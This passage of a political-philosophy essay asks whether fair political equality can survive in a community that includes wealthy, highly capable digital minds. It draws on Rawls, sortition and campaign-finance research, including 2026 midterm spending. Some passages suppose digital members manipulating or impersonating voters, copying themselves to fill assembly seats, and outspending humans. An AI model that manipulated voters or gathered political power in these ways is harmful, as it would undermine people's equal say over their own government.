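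Boston Review's critic calculates that about 99.997% of citizens would have no direct influence over policy at any given time under Guerrero's scheme. Guerrero replies that people would take turns. He estimates that a person would have a roughly 12% chance of serving at some point in life (Greene 2026, *Lottocracy*), and he considers this more meaningful than the tiny chance that one vote will decide an election. But a person who serves once at 30 may have to obey other people's laws for another 50 years. *Can We Save Democracy?* (Nwanevu 2026) compares people who are passed over to holders of losing lottery tickets, who are no richer for having had a chance to win.

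Assembly members chosen by lot may resemble the public, but this gives the public little control over them. Pénigaud de Mourgues reports that most members of the climate convention, when asked whom they represented, answered "myself" or people like themselves. By the end, they distrusted the general public even more than the government. Greene adds that mass movements have no obvious way to change the direction of a system without elections. If humans came to think an assembly was giving too much away to digital minds, they would have no opposition party to vote for.

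Scott would meet these objections by letting the public vote in other ways. Citizens could approve members before they took office, recall those who performed badly, or rank the issues each legislature should consider. Lafont and Urbinati also see a use for assemblies, which could select and improve proposals that citizens start and later ratify.

These votes would restore some public control, but they would also bring back campaigns. A digital member could not help to elect a legislator, but it could spend $1 million on a campaign to recall one, and other legislators would see that it could do the same to them. The more often the public can overrule an assembly, the more the community needs limits on political spending. Sortition can therefore replace such limits only if the public gives up most of its control, which is a serious drawback in a reform meant to make citizens more equal.

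### How many seats digital members would get

In a lottery, the digital members' expected share of seats depends only on their number. An assembly of 100 members drawn from all 1,001,000 would include 0.1 digital members on average, and about nine in ten such assemblies would include none. These figures change if the organisers draw only from volunteers or count every copy as a separate member.

| Who is in the draw | Expected digital seats out of 100 |
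|---|---|
| All one million humans and all 1,000 digital members | 0.1 |
| All 1,000 digital members, but only the 6% of humans who volunteer | 1.6 |
| One million humans and one million digital minds, after each digital member becomes 1,000 minds that all count | 50 |
| One million humans and 1,000 lineages, with one ticket for each lineage | 0.1 |

The second row uses roughly the response rate of the British climate assembly. Digital members might accept more often than humans because they could leave a copy to do their usual work. A quota could correct this, but a quota of 0.1 seats has to be rounded to none or one. Compulsory service, which Bagg wants for his juries, would avoid the problem.

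Copying has a much larger effect, since it can let a few digital members fill half the assembly without any campaigning. A single digital member that made a million copies of itself could expect to fill about 50 seats. A lottery therefore needs a rule for counting copies as much as an election does. Giving each lineage one ticket would restore the original share, though copies that had grown apart for years might reasonably object to sharing a ticket.

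The low figure is also a problem for the digital members. Scott argues that a lottery helps permanent minorities because it gives them seats in proportion to their numbers, whereas a majority can shut them out of every election. This helps a minority of 10%, which would usually have several members in the assembly, but does little for a minority of 0.1%. An assembly deciding whether to tax computing hardware, or whether employers may delete old digital minds, could usually hear from digital members only as outside witnesses.

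### One very able member in the room

A digital member might have great influence in the one assembly in ten that included it. Real assemblies already have dominant members. Porter's *Policy by the People* retells Landemore's account of "Omar", a surgeon in the French climate convention who shouted at an expert to stop treating the members like children. The others liked and respected him. Porter thinks leaders of this kind would emerge in any assembly, and that quieter members would gradually let them take over. Pénigaud de Mourgues also noticed that a few persuasive advocates drew attention to their own causes and away from other issues.

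Studies of small groups support the worry that a few members will dominate discussion. In a 1950s study of mock juries, the sociologist Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues found that three of the twelve jurors usually did at least half of the talking. Men and people with higher-status jobs spoke more. People who hardly speak have little chance to change others' minds, although talking a lot does not guarantee influence.

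The rules of discussion can reduce such gaps. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, asked groups of five to agree on how to redistribute money. Where women were in the minority, they spoke much less than men if the group decided by majority vote, but the gap disappeared if everyone had to agree. Requiring unanimity would protect a quiet human from being ignored, but it would also give a veto to a digital member, which might be better than anyone else at holding out for what it wanted.

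A digital member may gain more influence from reading and writing quickly than from speaking. Facilitators could limit each member's speaking time, and most discussion takes place at small tables, so it would talk to only a few people at once. But it could read every document before the others had finished the summary, then offer to write the first draft. In a convention that has to produce 149 proposals in seven sessions, tired members might accept. To reduce this advantage, facilitators could ask several members to write competing drafts, or have each table write its own before seeing any others.

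Humans could also use AI systems to keep up with digital minds. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, suggests that language models could help assemblies with translation, summaries, writing and moderation, but thinks this potential is still largely unrealised.

Some experimental evidence suggests that such help can work. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system that reads a small group's written opinions and drafts a statement the whole group might endorse. The members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Because everyone contributes in writing, confident speakers have less of an advantage.

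The experiment tested whether people liked the statements, not whether the system could resist attempts to bias them. A system that summarises everyone's opinions has much the same power as the facilitators whom Pénigaud de Mourgues worried about, but over every table at once. A digital member who owned the company supplying the system could influence the assembly without winning a seat. An assembly could protect itself by comparing summaries from rival suppliers and letting its members check each summary against what they had written.

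## Does greater ability give an unfair advantage?

A digital member with no more money than a bus driver could still win most political arguments by reading faster and reasoning better. Rawls's guarantee of fair value does not forbid this, because he compares only the chances of citizens who are "similarly gifted and motivated". People can therefore agree that wealth should not give anyone more political influence and still disagree about whether greater ability may do so.

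### How a few members could hold nearly all the influence

Suppose the community of one million humans and 1,000 digital members caps political spending at $100 per member, and everyone spends the full amount. Suppose also that the digital members are so good at research and argument that they have 95% of the influence over legislation. Nobody can measure influence this precisely, but made-up figures help illustrate what the formula allows.

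| | Members | Share of all influence | Share for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, rich or poor | 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.000005% |
| Digital members, rich or poor | 1,000 | 95% | 0.095% |

The community satisfies Rawls's formula because a rich human has no better chance of political influence than an equally able and motivated poor one, and the same is true among the digital members. Yet each digital member has 19,000 times as much influence as a human, a wider gap than the 10,000-to-one difference in spending that violated the formula.

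Rawls used a similar comparison for jobs, where people with the same talent and motivation should have the same prospects whatever their class. This made sense for humans because every social class contains some gifted speakers, and even the best of them lose arguments. But in a community with digital members, nearly all the exceptional ability might belong to one small group with shared interests, such as low taxes on computing hardware.

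Motivation causes a similar problem. A developer could build 500 digital minds that never tire of politics. The formula would then compare their chances only with those of equally tireless members, a group that would include few humans.

### Influence through better argument

One response is to accept the gap. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a citizen's impact on politics from her influence. Her impact is the difference she makes through her own vote, while her influence also includes the difference she makes by changing how other people vote. A nurse who uses her understanding of hospital budgets to persuade 200 neighbours to oppose a closure has the same impact as each of them but much more influence.

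As Li (2022) explains, Dworkin argued in *Sovereign Virtue* that equality gives people no claim to equal political power once they have fair shares of resources. On this view, the neighbours have no complaint against the nurse if she has no more than her fair share of money. To equalise their influence, the community would have to stop her from learning or talking about hospitals, and everyone would vote knowing less.

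Dworkin also compared democracy to an orchestra, in which each musician intends to contribute to a performance that nobody could give alone. A soloist may shape the performance more than the triangle player does, but both belong to the orchestra. The comparison suggests that digital members could lead public debate while humans remained full members of the community.

Dworkin's argument does not help digital members who are 10,000 times as rich as humans unless their fortunes are fair shares. It also works best when listeners can judge what they hear. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, notes that someone who understands a difficult mathematical proof can produce its key steps. Other people have to trust the mathematicians. Agar admits that the claim that 0.99 recurring equals 1 still seems absurd to him, and that he believes it because better mathematicians do.

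Voters who read a digital member's 4,000-page pension plan might be in the same position. Trusting the member could be sensible if its earlier plans had worked. But the member might gain a great deal from a plan that invests everyone's pension in computing hardware, while a mathematician gains nothing if Agar believes her about 0.99 recurring.

### Talent that nobody deserves

Rawls's own theory contains an argument for extending fair value to differences in ability. He held that people no more deserve their natural talents than they deserve rich parents. The difference principle therefore lets talented people earn more only if this also benefits the worst-off. His formula for political influence does not limit the advantages of talent in this way, and a critic could fairly ask why.

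One answer is that income is easier to redistribute than political influence. A government can tax a gifted surgeon and spend the money on other people, and her patients still get their operations. It cannot take influence from a gifted speaker without silencing her or making her argue worse, which also deprives her listeners of her best arguments. A lottery for public office can give members equal chances of holding it without silencing anyone, but able members can still persuade whoever wins.

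A milder rule would let talent bring greater influence only if the people with less influence benefited. Estlund points out that Rawls made similar exceptions for unequal income, opportunity and votes, which can all be just if they make the people with less better off. For votes, the benefit must be better protection of those people's other liberties. Estlund does not argue that the same exception applies to talent, but if it did, humans could accept the digital members' greater influence as long as it made human freedoms safer.

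The community would then have a reason to help less able members instead of hindering more able ones. Courts already do this when they give a poor defendant a lawyer but let the prosecutor argue as well as she can. A government could pay for a guardian AI, of the kind Bostrom and Shulman suggest, to advise humans on each bill.

### Ability that money can buy

Rawls's formula treats talent and wealth as separate, but for software they often are not. Suppose one of two identical copies of a digital economist rents ten times as much hardware and can then study ten bills in the time the other takes to study one. The formula permits this gap if the community compares their abilities after the rental, but not if it compares them before, since they were equally gifted then and the gap comes from money.

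The earlier comparison fits Rawls's purpose better, since he would not have counted an expensive education as a natural gift. Much of a rich digital member's advantage could therefore violate fair value, even if the principle does not cover talent. The principle would apply to extra hardware, paid upgrades and hired assistants, and equally to a human billionaire's use of an AI system that writes better speeches than anyone else can afford.

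Buying ability can also make a contest fairer. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) describes a student, Jane, who cannot afford the textbook her classmates use but has a drug that improves her thinking. Taking the drug puts her classmates at a disadvantage, but perhaps they cannot object to this, because they already had an unfair lead. A poor human with a cheap AI assistant might be in Jane's position.

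The comparison becomes harder when the money was spent before the digital mind existed. A company might spend $1 billion designing one mind and $1 million designing another, then give both the same hardware. The better mind did not buy its ability, and no earlier, less able version of it existed to compare with the other mind. Anyone who objects to its influence probably has to object to unequal talent as well as unequal wealth.

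### Equality above a threshold

Rawls's theory of political equality needs only a lower limit on ability, though some philosophers think such equality makes sense only among beings whose abilities fall within a limited range. *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value* explains that, for Rawls, citizens are equal because they all have the two moral powers at least to the minimum degree that full cooperation requires. Rawls compared this to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however close they are to the edge. A digital mind with an exceptional sense of justice would be no more of a citizen than a human with an ordinary one.

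Societies restrict some people for their own good, and may stop adults with serious cognitive impairments from voting or managing their money. The American philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what would happen if cognitive enhancement raised the minimum ability required for these freedoms. He imagined a large population as far above today's normal adults in intelligence as normal adults are above people with such impairments, and asked whether the enhanced could rightly restrict everyone else. *Human Enhancement Ethics* (Bostrom and Savulescu, 2008) summarises his argument.

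The answer depends partly on what competence means. If it requires having ability not too far below that of the people around you, the arrival of much cleverer people could make normal adults incompetent. If it only requires enough ability for life's ordinary tasks, normal adults would remain competent unless those tasks changed, though cleverer people may change them. Streiffer (2010), in *Human Enhancement*, quotes Wikler's worry that normal people could not "navigate the society that the cognitively-enhanced create for themselves".

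Suppose the digital members replace ordinary mortgages with contracts whose terms change every minute. A woman who managed her mortgage well last year can no longer do so, although she is as intelligent as before. Wikler tentatively concluded that the enhanced might have a duty to make some decisions for people like her. According to Streiffer, Wikler found that neither account of competence gave her a secure right to run her own life. He even thought that insisting on this right might be unfair to the more intelligent, because keeping society simple would burden them.

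Douglas describes a political harm that enhancement could do to people who are not enhanced. Adults run institutions that children and some disabled adults cannot take part in effectively, and superenhanced beings might claim a similar right to set up a political system too complicated for ordinary humans.

Wikler is right that competence depends partly on how a society arranges its affairs, but this does not entitle the most able members to arrange them as they like. If a city replaced its ramps with stairs, the stairs would not justify keeping wheelchair users at home. Humans should have a say in whether the community adopts the new mortgages, so they need their votes.

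The burden on the digital members still matters. If being limited to simple contracts halved what they could produce, humans might owe them some accommodation, such as letting them use complicated contracts among themselves. But someone who cannot manage a complicated contract may still know whether a law treats her badly. Countries can set different standards for financial decisions and for voting, and in 2006 Britain abolished its common-law rule that barred people with mental incapacity from voting.

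The comparison with children is also weak. Children lose little by waiting for the vote, because nearly all of them will get it when they grow up, but humans could not expect to grow into digital minds.

### Buchanan on equal moral status

The philosopher Allen Buchanan offers humans a different kind of protection by arguing that enhancement cannot give anyone a higher moral status than an ordinary person. As Agar explains, Buchanan thinks a being is a person if it can reason about what to do and answer to others for its actions, and that doing these things better does not raise its moral status. Greater ability would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

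If Buchanan is right, being cleverer does not make a digital member's interests count for more. But this does not answer Wikler, who asked about competence, not worth. For example, a parent can think her child's life matters as much as her own and still not let the child sign a lease.

Agar also disputes Buchanan's claim about status. He distinguishes a strong threshold, above which no improvement matters, from a weak one, above which only large improvements matter. A language school uses weak thresholds to sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class differ in ability, but one who improves enough moves up. Similarly, all humans might be in the same moral class because the differences between them are small, and a far more able mind might belong in a higher one.

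Agar thinks humans could not describe this higher status, because understanding it would require abilities they lack. He suggests that humans defer to sincere beings who are much more intelligent, as students defer to mathematicians. This is a poor way to settle political rights, because a digital member who concluded that digital minds deserved more power would be judging its own case, and humans could check neither its reasoning nor its sincerity. Agar also thinks it would be wrong to create beings with a higher status, because their needs would take precedence over those of humans.

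### Extra votes for better judgement

Superior judgement might justify extra votes even if everyone's interests count equally. Estlund stresses that Rawls's theory could permit the extra votes Mill proposed for wiser citizens, even when no catastrophe threatened. Rawls compared the state in some respects to a ship, whose passengers might sensibly give up some control to travel safely.

Mill rejected property as a test of judgement except as a temporary measure, so digital members could not claim extra votes on the basis of wealth. They would have to show that they had better judgement about justice as well as economics. A digital economist might predict the effects of a tax more accurately than any human but not care whether humans could afford it. It would also have its own interests at stake in laws about hardware or copying.

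The number of extra votes creates another difficulty:

| Votes for each digital member | Digital share of all votes | Share of human votes they would need for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | about 50% |
| 2 | 0.2% | about 50% |
| 500 | 33% | about 25% |
| 1,001 | just over 50% | none |

A second vote for each digital member would almost never change a result, so it could do little to improve the laws. With 500 votes each, digital members could improve many laws, but they could also pass one that three quarters of humans opposed. It would be hard to find a number of votes that let them improve the laws without also letting them override a large majority of humans.

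Plural voting might also damage the self-respect of people with fewer votes. Estlund replies that feeling insulted does not prove an arrangement is unjust. Some white Americans may feel threatened by the country's growing non-white population, for example, but this does not make the policies behind that growth unjust. In his view, extra votes for better judgement do not imply that anyone's interests matter less.

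But Estlund's examples of acceptable inequality are mostly temporary. He cites W. E. B. Du Bois, the American sociologist and civil rights leader, who wanted everyone to have the vote but accepted that some inexperienced voters might have to wait. Estlund also imagines giving children over ten a vote that counts for less than an adult's. Both groups could expect an equal vote later. Humans who had fewer votes because digital minds were more intelligent might never get an equal vote, and would have a better reason to feel that the law had made them inferiors.

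Estlund finds a further obstacle in Rawls's later work, which requires people to justify basic political arrangements in terms that other reasonable citizens can accept. Reasonable people may reject any test of who votes well. A test based on education, for instance, could be biased because education is linked to race and class. An examination for digital members would raise similar doubts, since humans might be unable to mark it and digital members would have a conflict of interest in marking their own. Estlund does not think this settles the matter, because nobody has said exactly which objections count as reasonable.

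Rawls's theory does not rule out extra votes for digital members, but its conditions would be very hard to meet. The theory could even support extra votes for humans. Estlund suggests that a historically unjust society might give extra votes to groups whose liberties are persistently at risk. Humans who kept losing to more persuasive digital minds could be such a group, and so could a digital minority with 0.1% of the votes.

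Li finds plural voting implausible, and thinks that if theories of fair distribution like Dworkin's cannot explain why everyone should have an equal vote, they need a better account of moral equality. On this view, an equal vote is part of treating people as equals, so a digital member could not earn a second vote by being wiser.

### Reasons, volume, fluency and manipulation

A digital member can persuade many humans without giving them good reasons. It may repeat itself more often than anyone else could afford to, make a weak argument sound convincing, or deceive them. Rawls's formula treats these methods differently.

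| Method | Example | Does Rawls's formula condemn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | Finding an error in the budget that anyone can check | No |
| Volume | Sending every voter 50 messages a day | Yes, if other members cannot afford to do the same |
| Fluency | Making a weak case sound convincing | Only if the skill was bought |
| Manipulation | Posing as a voter's neighbour and inventing a crime wave | Only if wealth makes it easier |

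Flooding voters with messages is the clearest violation of fair value, because voters have limited time to read and a wealthy digital mind can pay to send more messages or run more copies of itself. Manipulation is worse, but fair value is the wrong principle for dealing with it. If two candidates with equal budgets told equally effective lies, they would have equal chances of influence, and both would wrong the voters. A community needs laws against fraud and impersonation that apply to everyone, including a poor human who spends no money on spreading a lie.

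If fair value extended to ability, natural fluency could count as an unfair advantage, but so might having good reasons, since finding an error in the budget takes talent too. Bostrom and Savulescu report Peter Singer's point that if everyone became six inches taller, nobody would gain an advantage. Fluency is partly like height, because a fluent speaker gains most when opponents are less fluent, but the whole community benefits when someone finds an error in the budget. A defender of the extension could perhaps limit the first kind of advantage and leave the second alone, although most good speeches contain some of each.

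### What would settle the dispute

To find out where a digital member's influence comes from, researchers could give voters its argument, then an opponent's reply, an independent adviser and a month to think. If the voters still agreed with the argument, good reasons would be a plausible explanation. If most of them changed their minds, the argument's initial success probably owed more to fluency or pressure. Comparing how many people an AI system and a human can persuade would not show the source of their influence, because both good arguments and clever tricks change minds.

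Experiments could also give every digital member the same hardware and measure how much of the advantage remained. The part that disappeared would be an advantage bought with money, which Rawls's formula already covers.

Even if digital members won with sound arguments and equal budgets, people could still disagree about whether their advantage was fair. A follower of Dworkin could say that humans had lost nothing they were entitled to. Someone who thinks equality requires that no group stand permanently below another could still object, even if every law improved. That objection would be much weaker if humans sometimes heard the digital members' best arguments, rejected them and prevailed.

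## Does money buy influence, and do spending limits reduce it?

If 1,000 digital members paid for 91% of a community's political advertising, we couldn't tell from that figure alone how much influence they had. Voters might ignore the advertisements, but legislators might give big donors more of their time. Policy might also follow the wishes of the rich even if they gave nothing to campaigns. Researchers study these possibilities separately and have found stronger evidence that money buys meetings with legislators than that it buys votes.

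### Campaign money and votes

Winning candidates usually spend more than losers, but this is poor evidence that money wins elections, because donors like to give to candidates who are likely to win anyway. Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994) addresses this problem by comparing elections in which the same two candidates faced each other. Because the candidates stayed the same, a change in the vote was easier to attribute to a change in spending. Levitt found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

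Experiments also find small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements, mostly from the 2016 presidential campaign, on about 34,000 people. Watching one moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points on average.

Repeated advertising can do more, at least briefly. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let political scientists randomize when and where about $2 million of its early advertising would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) report in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* that a heavy week of television raised Perry's support by around five points, but most of the gain was gone a week later. A digital member with $1 million a year could keep advertising until polling day, so this fading would be less of a problem for it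 than for a donor who can afford only one week of airtime.

Money seems to matter most when voters know little about the candidates. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2018) combined 49 field experiments, mostly on canvassing, phone calls and mail. Its best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. It did find persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw 2022) similarly found larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races.

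Digital members who wanted cheap influence would therefore do better to spend on an obscure ballot measure about hardware taxes than on a presidential election. The risk to fair value is also greatest in little-noticed votes, because few humans would be paying attention.

### Donations and meetings

A donor may care less about who wins than about whether the winner will listen. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donors get more access. A liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members to discuss a bill. Everyone who hoped to attend had given money to political campaigns, but the group randomly described them to some offices as local constituents and to others as local donors.

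When the request mentioned only constituents, 2.4% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5% when it mentioned donors. Because the requests were randomly assigned, the difference is hard to explain by anything except the word "donor".

The experiment's percentages are based on only about a dozen meetings, all the offices belonged to Democrats, and nobody measured whether a meeting changed a vote in Congress. The requests also left out how much the donors had given, so the results cannot show whether someone who gives $5 million gets more time than someone who gives $500.

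Even so, unequal access is a direct problem for Rawls's standard. If the bus driver and the car dealer care equally about the parking tax but only the dealer can get an appointment, they do not have roughly equal chances of influence, even if the meeting changes nothing. A court that followed Justice Kavanaugh's 2026 opinion on party spending would see the dealer's advantage as ordinary access that the government has no legitimate reason to prevent.

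### Whose wishes policy follows

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tried to measure the link between wealth and policy as a whole. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in federal policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, noted which major interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

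Gilens and Page then estimated how strongly each group's views predicted the outcome with the other groups' views held constant. When support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, the chance of adoption rose from about 18% to about 45%. Support among middle-income Americans made almost no difference once they accounted for the affluent and interest groups. In a later reply to critics on Election Law Blog, they repeated that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence" over what their government does.

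The main difficulty is that the rich and the middle usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, reanalysed the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of both groups were on the same side in 89.6% of them. That left 185 disagreements:

| Proposal | Number | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in favour, middle opposed | 107 | 40 | 67 |
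| Middle in favour, rich opposed | 78 | 20 | 58 |

The rich got their way 98 times (the government adopted 40 changes they wanted and did not adopt 58 they opposed) and the middle 87 times. That is 53% against 47%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The rich were more successful at getting new policies adopted. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only they favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured. Not all of their wins were conservative. For example, a majority of the rich, but not of the middle, supported access to the abortion pill RU-486.

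When two groups' opinions move together so closely, it is hard to tell statistically which group the government is following, and Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's test tends to underestimate the influence of the middle class. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, added that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent, because the proposals most popular with one group tend to be most popular with the other.

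These critics show that Gilens and Page overstated how often ordinary Americans lose, but not that ordinary Americans have equal influence. People with no influence over policy can still get the policies they want if the rich want them too. Rawls's guarantee concerns influence, so a violation of it can go unnoticed while rich and poor agree.

Evidence from other countries is more encouraging for the middle class. In the advanced democracies, taxes and benefits have largely followed middle-class economic interests for decades, even as incomes became less equal, and the rich have had little influence on redistribution except when parties they supported were in government. Across 93 countries, redistribution matches the wishes of people of lower socioeconomic status better than those of people in the middle or at the top. That is only a correlation, and poorer people may partly adjust their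 wishes to what their government already does. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) compares opinion and policy on a wide range of issues in many countries and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

This research suggests that affluent people have somewhat more influence than others but are far from controlling policy. "Affluent" here means a household at about the 90th income percentile, which in America earns roughly three times as much as one in the middle. Such a household is more like a couple of established professionals than a billionaire. The Heritage Foundation's *Does Rising Income Inequality Threaten Democracy?* points out that there are almost no data on the opinions of the wealthiest 1%, because pollsters ask about income and seldom about net worth.

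The limited evidence suggests that very rich people disagree with the public more. *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013) reports interviews with 83 people from the Chicago area, most of them multimillionaires. Of these, 35% thought the government should spend whatever is necessary to give every child a really good public school, compared with 87% of the general public. The sample is tiny, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

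### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The morning after the American midterm elections of November 2026, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the AI industry's political groups had done poorly and that groups favouring stricter AI safety rules had done well. This looks at first like evidence that money has little power. Hashim also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

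By 6 November, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Of this, groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's political power spent $44.4 million. Another tracker put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

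| Group | Main backers | General election record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mainly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

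Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in the general election. Reported totals range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a New York City seat in the House. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost even though the group supporting him spent more. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear what the industry gained.

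The companies and their executives had far more money available than these groups spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI developers and a few executives and investors to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Some of that money was not meant for elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic, for instance, barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from spending the company's donations on them.

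### Why the defeats don't show that money is powerless

Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans in November 2026, and most of the losing candidates in these races were Republicans. Gage warns that this makes the effect of the money hard to separate from the national swing. The warning also applies to the winners. If ten candidates all lose after being opposed, their losses are weaker evidence that the opposition mattered when nine of them belong to a party that is losing nearly everywhere.

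A single election result is weak evidence of what political spending does, as the cryptocurrency industry's spending in Ohio shows. In 2024 its main super PAC, Fairshake, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Two years later the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*). Suppose, for illustration, that the industry's money moved the result two percentage points against Brown each time. If he would have won by one point without it in 2024 and by six points in 2026, the spending would have defeated him in 2024 and seemed useless in 2026, even though its effect was the same size.

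Win rates are also misleading. Fairshake boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. According to Steinhorn's *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (2026), Elon Musk spent $446 million and backed the winner in only one of 21 races. Neither figure shows how the same candidates would have done without the money.

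Spending by one side can also cancel out spending by the other. *In Top Senate Races, Parties Spend to a Tie* (Vandewalker 2026) notes that Democrats matched or nearly matched Republicans in the most expensive Senate contests. If two campaigns spend $100 million each and finish about even, the money may look useless, although either campaign would probably have done much worse if it alone had spent nothing. The 2026 results are therefore weak evidence about a community in which digital members outspend humans by ten to one, at least if the digital members agree with one another.

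Finally, money can influence politicians before anyone spends it. Waldman (2026) reports in *$1 billion in Secret Cash Is Reshaping the Midterms* that consultants warned Democratic candidates in September not to talk about regulating AI, in case technology companies suddenly spent millions against them. If a candidate changed her campaign on this advice, spending data would not show it. Hashim expects the industry's defeats to weaken such threats, because members of Congress now have less reason to be afraid.

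A failed threat may even reduce a donor's access. *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report that crypto lobbyists met a "wall of resentment" when they tried to rebuild relations with Democrats after the election. Rich donors can misjudge politics like anyone else, but a donor with enough money can lose one election and try again. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million for the next one.

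### What spending limits have done

Rules that set different spending limits for similar places provide better evidence than a comparison of countries with and without limits. Such a comparison would show little, because the countries differ in so many other ways.

In 2016, Brazil introduced limits on how much candidates for mayor could spend. Each town's limit depended on the most any candidate had spent there in the previous election. Under the formula, towns just above a certain level of past spending got a limit roughly a quarter higher than towns just below it. The two groups were otherwise alike, so the different limits probably caused any later differences between their elections.

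*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) found that the stricter limit attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average and relied less on their own money to fund their campaigns. Sitting mayors were also less likely to be re-elected. The limit therefore helped challengers without much money, which is close to what Rawls wanted. But the study found no significant short-term improvement in services such as schools and health care, so a fairer contest for office may not quickly change what the government does.

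Britain has limited candidates' spending since the 1880s. *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (Fouirnaies 2021) uses data on more than 70,000 parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2019. Parliament changed the formula for the limit several times, affecting some constituencies and not others, so Fouirnaies could compare how their elections changed. Where the limit rose, candidates spent more, mainly on advertising. Fewer people stood, elections became less competitive, and sitting members increased their lead in money and votes. Labour candidates lost out most, presumably because they had less extra money to spend.

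The Brazilian and British results count against the worry that spending limits protect incumbents, since challengers did better under tighter limits. But these limits applied equally to every candidate and still allowed enough spending for a real campaign, unlike the £5 limit that Britain once imposed on Phyllis Bowman.

*Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?* (Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz 2022) examines what donors get in return. In Colombia, the limit on a contribution to a candidate jumps when a municipality's size crosses certain thresholds. Where limits were looser, the winning candidate's donors received more public contracts, and of higher value. Those contracts also had more cost overruns and delays. Because competition between candidates hardly changed, the researchers thought looser limits gave a few donors more influence over the winner. Taxpayers gained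 from tighter limits, as did businesses that had not donated.

The Colombian study is the best evidence that a limit can reduce the influence of wealth over government decisions, and it fits both the American idea of corruption and Rawls's idea of fair value. But a contract is an unusually clear favour. A limit might be less effective against a donor who wants a lower tax rate for everyone who owns computing hardware, because that donor can also argue for the lower rate in public.

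None of these three studies tested a cap on independent expenditures, where nearly all the digital members' money could go if the community capped only contributions. The limits compared in the Brazilian study were also only about a quarter apart, whereas a cap of $10,000 would cut each digital member's possible spending by 99%. These findings support the general idea that tighter limits help poorer candidates, but they don't show how well a cap on rich spenders outside the campaign would work, or how much money would escape it.

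### Members thousands of times richer

Each digital member of the community has 10,000 times a human's political budget, far outside the range covered by nearly all research on human donors. Political Wire's *Midterm Megadonors Favor Republicans* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Americans had raised about $9.8 billion for the midterms by early October 2026, with about an eighth coming from the 20 largest donors and donor groups. The total is about $29 per American. The digital members could spend $1,000 per human in their community, roughly 35 times as much, and would provide 91% of the money, compared with the eighth provided by the top 20 in the US.

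The extra money might buy surprisingly little influence. People can watch only so many advertisements, and the hundredth probably persuades fewer of them than the first. If so, a digital member with 10,000 times as much money might have only ten or twenty times as much influence over votes. That would still violate Rawls's guarantee, but the injustice would be much smaller than if influence grew in proportion to spending.

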